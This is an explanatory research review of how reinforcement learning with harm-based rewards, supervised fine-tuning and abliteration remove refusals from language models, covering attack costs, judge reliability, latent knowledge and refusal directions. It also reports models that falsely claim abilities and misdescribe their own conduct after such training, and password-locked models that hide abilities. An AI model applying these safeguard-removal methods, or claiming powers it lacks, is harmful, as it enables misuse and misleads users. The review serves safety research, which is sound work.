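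The later scores may overstate how harmful the models became, because Cao used the same kind of harm score both to reward the models and to report the results. A model that learned to score highly without giving useful answers would still raise the reported harm. This may have happened, since one answer that Cao prints from late in training repeats phrases such as "highly unstable" many times and contains no usable instructions.

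### Training through a commercial service

All of these experiments used models whose weights the researchers could download. Companies now also sell RL as a service, in which the customer provides the prompts and rewards while the company generates the answers and updates the model. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, tested whether a customer could remove a model's refusals this way. They used Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, to train GPT-OSS-20B with a reward for harmful answers. Another language model then scored the trained model's replies to three sets of requests.

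| Test requests | Harmfulness score before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 5.34 | 53.00 |
| AdvBench | 0.17 | 67.69 |
| HarmBench | 0.25 | 79.20 |

The training prompts came from BeaverTails, a public collection of unsafe questions and answers, yet the scores rose more on the other two sets. The paper gives an average of 0.21 before training, but its three scores actually average 1.92, so the average rise was about 65 points.

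Huang and colleagues say such an attack can cost as little as $20, but they give no breakdown and mention a different model, Inkling, in connection with that figure. The cost of training GPT-OSS-20B is therefore unclear.

This independently supports the Microsoft result on the same model. The two groups used different training prompts, rewards and judges, and both started from scores close to zero on AdvBench and HarmBench. Russinovich and colleagues report higher rates after training, at 94% and 96% with the single prompt. Tinker uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), so the refusals disappeared after training only a small set of added weights, leaving the original weights unchanged.

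Harmful prompts can make a model less safe even when they make up only a small part of its training. In separate experiments on their own computers, Huang and colleagues drew a fifth of the tasks from harmful prompts and the rest from a simple card game. A small Qwen model learned to play the game, while its average harmfulness score on the same three test sets rose from 4.8 to 25.1, averaged over three training runs. So the model's refusals weakened but did not disappear.

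### Is RL more damaging than SFT?

Liu and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 96.0% after RL and 85.1% after SFT. That 11-point gap depends on a strict rule that counted only replies with the top grade of 5 as successes. The mean grades were much closer, at 4.94 and 4.81. Models trained by SFT often kept a disclaimer or an educational warning, while models trained by RL answered harmful requests as if they were routine questions. If the judge took off a point for disclaimers, some of the gap reflects tone more than how useful the answers were.

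RL's advantage over SFT in preserving ability also varies by model. On average, accuracy was almost five points higher after RL than after SFT, but nearly all of the difference came from the two Llama models. In each of the other three, accuracy after RL was within one point of accuracy after SFT.

An equal amount of training is hard to define for SFT and RL. Liu and colleagues went through the 64 prompts 25 times for SFT and 100 times for RL. They justify this by measuring each method at the point where it made the model most harmful, since SFT peaked early and then became less effective. But SFT reused the same 64 answers on every pass, whereas during RL the model wrote several new answers to each prompt every time. The early peak may mean that 64 answers are too few for SFT, and a larger set might have narrowed the gap.

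In *TokenBuncher*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave SFT much more data. To match computing power, they ran both methods on the same two graphics processors for about the same time, always under an hour. SFT made two passes through 15,000 harmful questions with answers from BeaverTails. RL used 4,000 questions without answers, and a small classifier supplied the reward. SFT results depend on the size of each update, so they tried three sizes. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B.

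| Training | Harmful replies, HarmBench | Harmful replies, StrongREJECT | School mathematics | General knowledge | Hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 5.8% | 89.4% | 57.2% | 15.0% |
| SFT, small updates | 22.8% | 30.0% | 87.6% | 57.1% | 30.4% |
| SFT, medium updates | 38.3% | 65.5% | 33.2% | 49.6% | 52.1% |
| SFT, large updates | 44.0% | 68.1% | 49.4% | 45.8% | 11.8% |
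| RL | 45.0% | 78.6% | 89.2% | 57.1% | 65.3% |

SFT with large updates produced nearly as many harmful replies as RL on HarmBench, but the model lost much of its mathematical ability. SFT with small updates preserved that ability but left most of the refusals in place. RL removed more refusals than any version of SFT and barely reduced the model's ability.

The last column matters most for real misuse. It shows accuracy on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions that the researchers rewrote to make the malicious purpose explicit. RL raised this accuracy from 15% to 65%, so the model could still use its knowledge after RL, which was not true after SFT with large updates. The rise does not show that RL taught the model anything dangerous, because a refusal presumably counts as wrong even when the model knows the answer.

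The pattern was similar but weaker in the other two models. In Ministral-8B, SFT with small updates raised the share of harmful replies on StrongREJECT from 20% to 69%, compared with 84% for RL, and slightly improved performance on school mathematics. So SFT does not always produce the harsh trade-off seen in Qwen2.5-7B.

The quality of the example answers could explain part of RL's advantage. All three versions of SFT imitated answers from the same dataset, and a model that imitates weak answers will tend to become weaker. In Qwen2.5-7B, medium updates cut the mathematics score by 56 points but the general knowledge score by only eight, possibly because the model learned to answer without working through the steps. Feng and colleagues did not include SFT on carefully reasoned harmful answers in this comparison, though someone with access to a strong model without safeguards could produce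 such answers.

RL also led to more harmful replies than SFT when both groups repeated the comparison with LoRA. Liu and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 95.1% for RL and 64.3% for SFT, averaged over their five models. Feng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful replies to 77.6% of StrongREJECT requests after RL and at most 66.5% after SFT.

DPO did worse than either method. It reached only 42.4% on Llama-3-8B when Liu and colleagues trained the model to prefer harmful answers to refusals. The model often repeated the request instead of answering it.

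RL therefore seems to have an advantage for the models and data that these groups used, but the advantage is clearer in how well it preserves the model's abilities than in how many refusals it removes. RL also has the practical advantage of needing no harmful example answers.

### How much depends on the judge

Three of the groups trained and tested the same version of Qwen2.5-7B and reported results as percentages, so comparing their figures shows how much the test and judge affect the outcome.

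| Study | Training prompts | Test requests | Judge | Before | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 64 | AdvBench and HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini, top grade only | 2.5% | 94.8% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | 1 | HarmBench, 100 requests | Llama Guard 3 | 11.0% | 88.0% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | 1 | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT evaluator | 9.0% | 49.8% |
| Feng and colleagues | 4,000 | HarmBench, 400 requests | BeaverDam-7B | 7.8% | 45.0% |
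| Feng and colleagues | 4,000 | StrongREJECT | BeaverDam-7B | 5.8% | 78.6% |

The final rates range from 45% to 95%. On HarmBench, the model trained on one prompt appears twice as harmful as the model trained on 4,000, but on StrongREJECT the model trained on 4,000 appears more harmful. Differences in training cannot easily explain why the order depends on the test, and differences between the judges probably account for much of it.

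There is direct evidence of a problem with Llama Guard 3, the Meta safety classifier that Russinovich and colleagues used for three of their five tests. After TwinBreak, Qwen3-8B solved only 3.6% of the school mathematics problems, down from 87.6%. The judges for SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT found almost no harmful help in its replies (1.1% and 0.5%), but Llama Guard classed about 80% of its replies as harmful on each of the other three tests. Two abliterated Ministral models show the same pattern. The most likely explanation is that the classifier counted incoherent text as harmful.

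Feng and colleagues had people label 480 replies and compared these labels with those from two classifiers. Llama Guard 3 marked many safe replies as harmful, and BeaverDam agreed more closely with the human labels. Liu and colleagues report strong agreement between GPT-4o-mini and human graders.

Every judge recorded a large increase when it scored the same model before and after training, so the judges' errors don't undermine the main result. The models trained by RL also kept most of their ability, so probably few of their replies were gibberish. But we can't say what share of refusals RL removes, because the judges' results differ.

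### Larger models

GPT-OSS-20B is the largest model in these experiments with scores from both before and after harmful RL. Most of the others have 7 to 14 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues found some sign that larger models are more resistant. When a fifth of the training tasks were harmful, the final harmfulness score was 37.1 for a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, 13.9 for one with 4 billion and 11.2 for one with 8 billion. They don't report the three models' initial scores, and resistance to a small share of harmful tasks may not last when every task is harmful. GPT-OSS-20B, which is larger than all three, lost most of its refusals.

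OpenAI has used the same approach on its own gpt-oss models, which include one with about 120 billion parameters. Feng and colleagues note that OpenAI used RL to look for the greatest harm these models could do, in a technical report released with them. Liu and colleagues leave the question open for closed models, which may differ in architecture and safety training.

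## Was the harmful behaviour already there, or did training create it?

Most of the harmful help that models give after harmful RL probably draws on knowledge they already had. After Microsoft's researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B on a single request for a fake news article, it also answered requests about malware, which it could not have learned about from that training. But besides removing refusals, harmful RL makes models claim to have done things they cannot do. Researchers also disagree about how far RL can build abilities that a model lacked. The question is harder to answer because people use the word "latent" to mean different things.

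### What "latent" can mean

A harmful behaviour may be latent in the sense that the model already shows it, but rarely. If a model refuses a request 999 times and answers it once, the answer is part of its present behaviour, and anyone who asks often enough will see it. Jones and colleagues forecast this kind of rare behaviour for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

A model may also have knowledge that it withholds. Pretraining teaches it chemistry and programming, and safety training teaches it to decline some questions about them. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), a model exhibits an ability if it does the task well on typical inputs, and possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt makes it do so. A prompt that contains a French dictionary is not a reasonable test of whether a model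 can translate French words, because the prompt supplies the ability. Under this definition, a model does not possess an ability that appears only after further training. This distinction matters for a company that lets customers send only text, but much less for an open-weight model that anyone can retrain.

People also use "latent" to mean that a model would deceive or sabotage unprompted if safety training did not hold it back. The harmful RL experiments cannot show this, because their test requests all ask for harm. A high score shows only that the model now does what users ask. To find a tendency to do harm unprompted, researchers would have to look for harm that nobody had requested. They would also have to test the original model, since harmful RL could itself create the tendency.

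Sampling a model repeatedly can directly measure how often it gives a rare answer. Retraining can give evidence that the model was withholding knowledge, but only if its answers are correct and the training could not have taught them. Judging whether training could have taught them requires some understanding of how RL affects rare answers.

### How RL makes a rare answer common

Suppose the starting model gives each possible answer y to a prompt with probability p(y), and the answer earns a reward r(y). With a KL penalty of weight β, RL looks for new probabilities π(y) that make this quantity as large as possible:

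Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / p(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the starting model. Because the new probabilities must add up to 1, the calculation needs an extra constant λ. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

r(y) − β(ln[π(y) / p(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for ln π(y) gives ln p(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. The best possible distribution is therefore

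p*(y) ∝ p(y) exp(r(y)/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives this derivation. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to work in control theory by Todorov and Kappen in the 2000s, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

RL multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose one response earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. With β at 0.1, its factor is e^10, or about 22,000. If that response had a starting probability of 0.001, its new probability is 22.03 / (22.03 + 0.999), or about 96%. The table gives this and other cases.

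| Starting probability | Best outcome with β = 0.1 | Best outcome with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002% | 33% |

With the penalty weight β at 0.1, RL can turn a one-in-a-thousand response into the usual one, but a one-in-a-billion response stays negligibly rare. Halving β squares the factor by which RL can multiply a response's odds, which raises the one-in-a-billion response to 33%. With no penalty, the formula sets no limit, and any response with a probability above zero could become the usual one.

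Language models give at least a tiny probability to every possible sequence of tokens. Any text is therefore "already in the model's distribution", so saying this about a harmful answer is informative only if someone estimates the answer's probability.

Real training may not reach the ideal end point that the formula describes. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small β can make the model collapse onto a few high-scoring outputs and lose the variety that the formula would preserve. GRPO also rescales the rewards within each group, so it does not follow the formula exactly. Still, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that if the model's probability of success under GRPO settles at a value, that value depends on the starting model's probability of success.

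### Rare answers must first turn up

The formula also assumes that training takes every possible answer into account, whereas GRPO learns only from the answers the model generates. A response with a probability of 0.05 has about a 34% chance of appearing at least once in a group of eight. For a probability of 0.001, the chance is about 0.8%, or one group in 125. A one-in-a-billion response would take about 125 million groups on average to appear, so training would normally end before the model produced it.

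In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this limit with a harmless target. They rewarded four models only for producing a particular film quotation in full.

| Model | Probability of the quotation before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
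| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model learned nothing from RL, so model size does not explain the pattern. When the researchers first used SFT to raise that model's starting probability to 42.8%, the same RL increased it to 100%.

Partial credit can overcome the limit. When Clay and colleagues scored answers by their similarity to the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a competition mathematics problem that it solved 3.9% of the time before training. Its success rate rose to 10.2% when they rewarded only the right answer, and to 92.2% when they rewarded each of five intermediate results. Some of the solutions it found with partial credit combined steps in ways that the researchers' worked solution did not.

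In the mathematics experiment, the scorer could identify correct intermediate results, so the reward gave the model a good deal of information about the solution. Most of the harmful RL experiments also gave partial credit, but the judge in Russinovich and colleagues' experiment had no list of correct steps for each request. Its scores could therefore have given the model much less information about what a correct answer contains.

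Learning can also spread from one prompt to another. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained small models to perform two operations on strings of digits, then used RL to reward them for combining the two. Before RL, Gemma-3-1B solved none of 150 test problems, even with 64 attempts at each. After RL, it solved an average of 47.6% of them per attempt. According to the training records, the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems in its early attempts, and what it learned from those successes carried over to problems it had never solved. But two Qwen models that could also perform each operation almost perfectly did not improve at all.

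The sampling limit therefore applies to the prompts used in training, not separately to every behaviour that training changes. On SORRY-Bench, the original GPT-OSS-20B complied with two of the ten fake-news requests and none of the ten malware or ten fraud requests. After Russinovich and colleagues trained it on their one fake-news request, it complied with all ten fake-news requests and nine of the ten in each of the other two categories. The model never had to produce an answer about malware during training. If the original model complied with the training request 20% of the time, about 83% of groups of eight responses would have contained a compliant one to reinforce.

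### Was the knowledge already there?

Safety-trained models can give some harmful answers before any harmful training. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that drawing more samples from such models under jailbreak prompts turns up harmful answers that a single attempt would usually miss. Nguyen and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they sampled Llama 2-7B-Chat repeatedly and got harmful answers to half of their requests without disguising the requests.

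Harmful RL provides no example answers, but this is weak evidence about where the knowledge came from, because the scores also carry information. The one-prompt result is much stronger evidence. Scores for fake news articles contain no information about how malware works, so whatever GPT-OSS-20B writes about malware must come mainly from its earlier training. The simplest explanation is that RL weakened the model's general tendency to refuse, and the model then used knowledge it already had.

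The same kind of training does not always have such broad effects. Russinovich and colleagues tested it on an image generator, a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that its makers had trained to avoid unsafe images. They rewarded the model for harmful images on 200 prompts about sexual content. On new prompts of that kind, the share of harmful images rose from 56% to nearly 90%. On prompts about violence and other disturbing subjects, the increases were smaller and less consistent.

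The researchers suggest that a language model's refusals work somewhat like a switch, and that turning it off gives access to broad knowledge. An image model may know some harmful subjects poorly, and its safety training may have partly suppressed the concepts themselves. It would then have to learn what it lacked, and training on sexual images would not teach it to depict violence. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. The image model was also far from safe at the start, and the same classifier supplied the reward and judged the results, so part of the rise may reflect images that suited the classifier. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that the harmful abilities safety training suppresses always remain intact.

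### More willing than able

A model that has stopped refusing may still give useless answers. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) tested for this in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They made three harmful versions of each model, one by RL, one by SFT and one by abliteration, which involves no training.

After harmful RL, the models claimed to have done things they could not do, such as acting outside the conversation without the tools to do so. They also invented information about things that do not exist. In the table, the false-acceptance rate is the share of questions about nonexistent things that the model answered without saying it did not know them. The last two columns come from a separate set of harmful requests. An answer counted as valid if it passed a further check designed to exclude made-up harmful content.

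| Model | False acceptance | Compliance with harmful requests | Valid share of compliant answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 60.8% | 23.6% | 84.0% |
| After abliteration | 75.5% | 68.7% | 78.3% |
| After SFT | 96.8% | 67.3% | 80.2% |
| After RL | 98.8% | 74.4% | 75.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 16.0% | 23.3% | 93.3% |
| After abliteration | 12.5% | 77.6% | 77.4% |
| After SFT | 98.3% | 46.0% | 67.1% |
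| After RL | 97.0% | 80.7% | 82.4% |

Llama is the clearest case of harmful training doing more than removing refusals. Removing its refusals through abliteration made it comply with most harmful requests but left its false-acceptance rate slightly below the original 16%. RL produced a similar level of harmful compliance but raised false acceptance to 97%. The reward for compliance seems to have taught Llama to say yes whether or not it could do what the user asked. The change was smaller in Qwen because the original model already accepted most of the false questions.

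In both models, a smaller share of compliant answers were valid after RL, so counting compliant answers exaggerates how much harmful help is available. The decline does not mean that the models lost knowledge, because before training they answered only about a quarter of the requests, and these may have been the easier or milder ones. Valid harmful answers roughly tripled as a share of all requests, from 19.8% to 56.2% in Qwen and from 21.8% to 66.4% in Llama, so most of the new compliance was real by this measure.

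Kabir and Tiganj then gave the RL-trained models another short round of RL that rewarded them for admitting when they could not do something. False acceptance fell to 2.0% in Llama and 78.8% in Qwen. Harmful compliance hardly changed in Qwen and fell by only five points in Llama. A model can therefore learn to admit its limits more often and still comply with harmful requests. The researchers did not repeat the training with different random starting conditions, so small differences may be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the rise from 16% to 97%.

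### Abilities hidden on purpose

Nobody knows exactly what a model with ordinary safety training could do if it did not refuse. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding known abilities in models of about 7 billion parameters. They trained the models to perform well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden performance by further training without the password.

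For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, SFT on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. A multiple-choice test took a few hundred examples. RL-style methods, in which the model learned from its own answers and a score of right or wrong, recovered most of the hidden ability to write code and to explain errors in code. They did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a weak model that had only a billion parameters and almost never found a right answer. A model locked into producing random tokens learned nothing from these methods.

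The researchers knew that the mathematical ability was there, yet RL recovered it poorly, which shows that RL can fail to bring out an ability a model has. An evaluator who gets no dangerous answers from RL alone therefore can't conclude that the model lacks the knowledge, because a few good examples may still recover it.

We can learn less from the experiment about what it means when RL succeeds. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that when training undoes a model's safety training, it is not always clear whether it is eliciting hidden abilities or reintroducing them. They avoided this ambiguity by building the hidden ability into their models. They also warn that abilities in real models are likely to be locked by something more complex than a password. In a small test, models trained from the start to hide an ability took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned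 to hide it later.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model, OpenAI tried to separate its willingness to help with harmful requests from its ability to do so. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied how much harm a skilled, well-funded attacker could do with the model. They trained one version by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its score on a difficult science test. They also trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

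The biology scores rose substantially. Most of the gain came from removing refusals and using a web browser, though the researchers also attribute some of it to greater ability. On one set of questions, the released model had scored zero because it refused them all. The model did not need to already contain the information it found with the browser, so not all of the improvement came from latent ability.

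The original model never refused the cybersecurity test tasks, so refusals were not hiding any ability that training could uncover. Further training improved its results only slightly, within the margin of error. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach. Cybersecurity is a useful comparison for biology because OpenAI's best training methods added little in this experiment when refusals were not limiting the model's performance.

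On most tests, the trained versions scored below o3, then a leading OpenAI model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded that the model did not reach "High" capability in either area. In biology, "High" means that a model can meaningfully help novices create known threats. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their data sets were small and their tools basic, so a better-equipped attacker might have gone further. The findings also apply to only one model, from August 2025, and a stronger one might gain more from the same training.

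### Does RL add abilities or only reweight them?

The gpt-oss results relate to a wider dispute, mostly about mathematics and programming, over whether RL gives models new abilities. The usual test compares a model before and after RL on pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. As k grows, the original model should catch up if RL only makes existing solutions more likely, but stay behind if RL adds new abilities.

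Yue and colleagues support the reweighting explanation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They found that the original models could already produce the reasoning in RL-trained models' answers, and that RL often narrowed the range of problems a model could solve. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports one run in which training made Qwen3-14B more reliable but able to solve fewer different problems. Its score rose by 2.1 percentage points with a single attempt but fell from 66.7% to 63.3% with 64 attempts.

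*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) comes closest to testing for withheld knowledge, because it measured the recall of facts. RL-trained models did much better than the original models with up to 64 attempts, but the gap was much smaller at 256. The paper concludes that RL mainly makes rarely recalled facts easier to recall. These models were not refusing to answer, so the comparison with safety training is indirect, but the results show that a model can store facts it almost never states.

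Most of the evidence that RL creates new abilities comes from agents, which act over many steps and use tools. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, 2026) found that the trained agent's lead over the original grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of the pattern in mathematics. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that trained agents stayed ahead across several RL algorithms and models. In *KARL* (2026), a trained search agent did better with two attempts than the original did with sixteen. Sixteen attempts are too few to rule out rare successes by the original, so the studies that allowed more attempts are more persuasive.

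The effect of RL also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL directly to a partly pretrained model and improved its results on school mathematics, both when it had one attempt at each problem and when it had 32. When supervised fine-tuning (SFT) came first, RL mainly made the model more reliable at what it could already do. Chat models have usually been through SFT, so this suggests harmful RL on them would tend to reweight existing behaviour.

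Other experiments test whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Qu describes work by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned two functions separately and then, through RL, learned to apply one to the result of the other. *Select and Improve* (2026) found no such learning unless SFT had included some combined problems. In Qu's own experiments, Gemma-3-1B learned without combined examples, but the two Qwen models did not. With 100 combined examples, Qwen3-1.7B went from 6.4% before RL to 45.2% after it. Qu concludes that there is no general answer, because the effect of RL depends on which parts of a task a model can do and whether it ever succeeds at the whole task.

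To answer a plain request for harmful information, a chat model mostly has to recall facts and write them up, which it already does for harmless requests. So when harmful RL makes a chat model comply, the training more likely reweighted existing behaviour than taught a new skill. This inference is riskier for an agent that learns to carry out a long harmful task, because the RL may have taught it how to combine the steps. Its success would then be weak evidence of what the original model could have done.

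## What changes inside a model that has stopped refusing?

A model that complies with dangerous requests after harmful RL may no longer recognise that they are harmful, or it may recognise this and comply anyway. Most of the evidence favours the second explanation. After harmful RL, two small models still judged harmful requests to be policy violations, and a reminder to think about safety made their answers much less harmful. But another model rated the same requests as less harmful after harmful RL than before, so the training may sometimes change the judgement too.

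### The refusal direction

A language model represents each token in a prompt as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which each layer of the network updates. Researchers can treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If harmful and harmless prompts produce points in different regions, the direction from the centre of one region to the centre of the other separates the two kinds of prompt.

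Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, calculated such a direction by subtracting one average from the other:

r = mean activations on harmful prompts − mean activations on harmless prompts

To remove the direction from a set of activations x, they scaled r to length 1, written r̂, and subtracted the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

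Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing when researchers removed the component along the direction r from their activations at every layer and token. Adding r to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. Abliteration makes the removal permanent by editing the weights so that their outputs have no component along r.

Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that each controlled refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, as did any mixture of the directions in a set with no negative weights. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety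 grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction, but pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect, making it refuse more requests of every sort, including harmless ones. A single direction can therefore control refusal effectively without being the whole mechanism, so a test that tracks only one direction may miss changes elsewhere.

### Recognising harm and refusing it

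A safety-trained model refuses most harmful prompts, so a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones could represent either harm or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished the two by studying harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

Zhao and colleagues read the model's activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, the few fixed tokens that follow the request and mark where the reply begins. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted had activations like those of other harmful requests. At the end of the template, their activations were more like those of other accepted requests. The model therefore seemed to encode harm at the first point and whether it would refuse at the second. In Llama 2, the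 cosine similarity between the harm direction and the refusal direction was only about 0.1, where 1 would mean they were the same direction and 0 that they were perpendicular.

Zhao and colleagues then tested what each direction does. They gave a model a harmless request and asked it whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. When they pushed the model's activations along the harm direction, the answer changed from "No" to "Certainly", but when they pushed along the refusal direction, it generally stayed "No".

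In a LessWrong discussion of the work, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is different from refusing to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making refusal words more likely. The test therefore shows that the two directions differ, but not that the refusal direction represents a decision to decline.

Zhao and colleagues also found that harmful SFT barely changed the model's internal signal of harm. However, *HARC* (2026), which studied harm and refusal directions in five model families, found that some jailbreaks work by suppressing the harm signal and others by suppressing the refusal signal.

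Part of the harm signal may form before safety training. An exploratory post, *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, reports that harm directions taken from late in pretraining had a modest effect when added to the finished chat model, while directions from any stage of post-training had a much stronger effect. If models learn to distinguish harm partly from pretraining text, it is less surprising that they still do so after further training removes refusals.

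In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation in the weights. They looked for weights that help a model write harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. These were only 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. The edited models gave far fewer harmful answers, even under jailbreaks that prevented them from refusing, but could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger. Weights chosen using one type of harm also mattered for other types. This may help explain why harmful RL on one request for fake news affected answers to so many other kinds of request.

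### Judging a request and complying with it

Recognising harm and acting on it are separate in a model, so harmful RL could change one without changing the other. Kabir and Tiganj tested for this in harmful versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B that they made by RL, SFT and abliteration. All three methods produced models whose answers to harmful requests scored close to the maximum of 5 for harmfulness.

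Kabir and Tiganj then showed each model the same kind of harmful request but asked it to assess the request instead of answering it. The model rated how far the request violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer was to contain usable harmful guidance. They took the ratings from the probabilities the model assigned to each option, so the wording of its reply did not affect the result.

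After RL, both models' ratings stayed close to the originals', so they complied with requests that they still rated as ones a safe assistant should refuse. After SFT, both models' ratings fell sharply. Abliteration lowered Qwen's ratings somewhat and Llama's hardly at all.

The models could judge requests accurately but were much worse at describing their own behaviour. The harmful versions of Qwen generally rated themselves very likely to refuse harmful requests. After RL, Llama's answers correctly described it as more likely than a typical assistant to comply, but the original Llama had given the same answer.

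In another test, the researchers added an instruction to consider, before answering, whether the request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse it. The table shows the average harmfulness of the answers on the five-point scale.

| Model | Harmful training | Plain request | With safety reflection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL | 5.00 | 1.00 | −4.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 4.8 | 4.1 | −0.7 |
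| Llama-3.1-8B | RL | 5.00 | 2.70 | −2.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 4.9 | 2.5 | −2.4 |

The RL-trained Qwen model's score fell from the top of the scale to the bottom without any change to its weights. Kabir and Tiganj conclude that models still respond to safety reflection after RL but hardly respond after SFT. Their Llama figures do not support the claim about SFT, because the SFT version's score fell slightly more than the RL version's and ended slightly lower.

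The two falls in Llama may have different causes. SFT had badly damaged the model, which afterwards solved only 2.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 76.9% for the original and 77.5% for the RL version. The longer prompt may have confused the SFT model, so that some of its answers scored lower for harm. The reflection instruction was also a strong hint to every model that refusal might be appropriate. The Qwen result therefore shows that a model can still act on its judgement of harm when prompted to, but not that it makes that judgement when given a plain request.

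### Comparing and repairing the models

Kabir and Tiganj also compared each harmful version's activations with the original's, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They used two methods. Representational similarity analysis measures how much a model's activations differ between each pair of prompts, then checks whether the same pairs are similar or different in another model. Centred kernel alignment also compares the overall pattern of activations across prompts.

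By both measures, the RL versions were the most like the originals, differing mainly in the later layers. The SFT versions differed most, in layers throughout the network. Abliterated Qwen resembled Qwen after RL, apart from larger differences in the deeper layers, while abliterated Llama began to differ from its original in much earlier layers.

The researchers used RL to train further versions of the model, each on eight prompts from a single category of harm, such as privacy or violence. On average, these models were highly harmful across 16 categories, although harmful behaviour spread less in the one trained on privacy. Their activations were more like one another's than like the original model's, which suggests that training on different harms leads to much the same internal change.

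To see whether the refusal direction was what the harmful models lacked, Kabir and Tiganj tried to restore it. For each prompt, they measured how strongly the original model's activations pointed along the refusal direction, a number a₀, and took the same measurement, a₁, in the harmful model. They then corrected the harmful model's activations h:

h′ = h + λ(a₀ − a₁)v

Here v is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. With λ at 1, the correction restores the original strength along v and changes nothing else. For example, if the strength along v were 6 in the original model and 2 in the harmful one, the correction would add 4.

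Restoring the signal along the refusal direction brought back much of the refusal behaviour in abliterated models, as expected, since abliteration had removed little else. SFT models did not recover. RL models recovered only partly, even though they had kept much more of the original signal than SFT models had. If RL had only weakened that signal, restoring it should have restored refusal as well as it did in the abliterated models. The partial recovery suggests that RL also changed how the later layers respond to the signal, or altered parts of the refusal mechanism outside this direction.

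After harmful RL on Llama-3-8B, Liu and colleagues tried to repair the model by repeating the process with the scores reversed, so that refusals scored highest. The attack success rate barely changed, from 96.86% to 96.48%, while accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 80.93% to 52.90%. On the distilled DeepSeek model, before any harmful training, the same reversed training cut the attack success rate from 29.05% to 0.36%. The repair may have failed on Llama because a model that almost never refuses gives RL few refusals to reinforce, so the failure does not prove that harmful RL had destroyed the basis for refusing.

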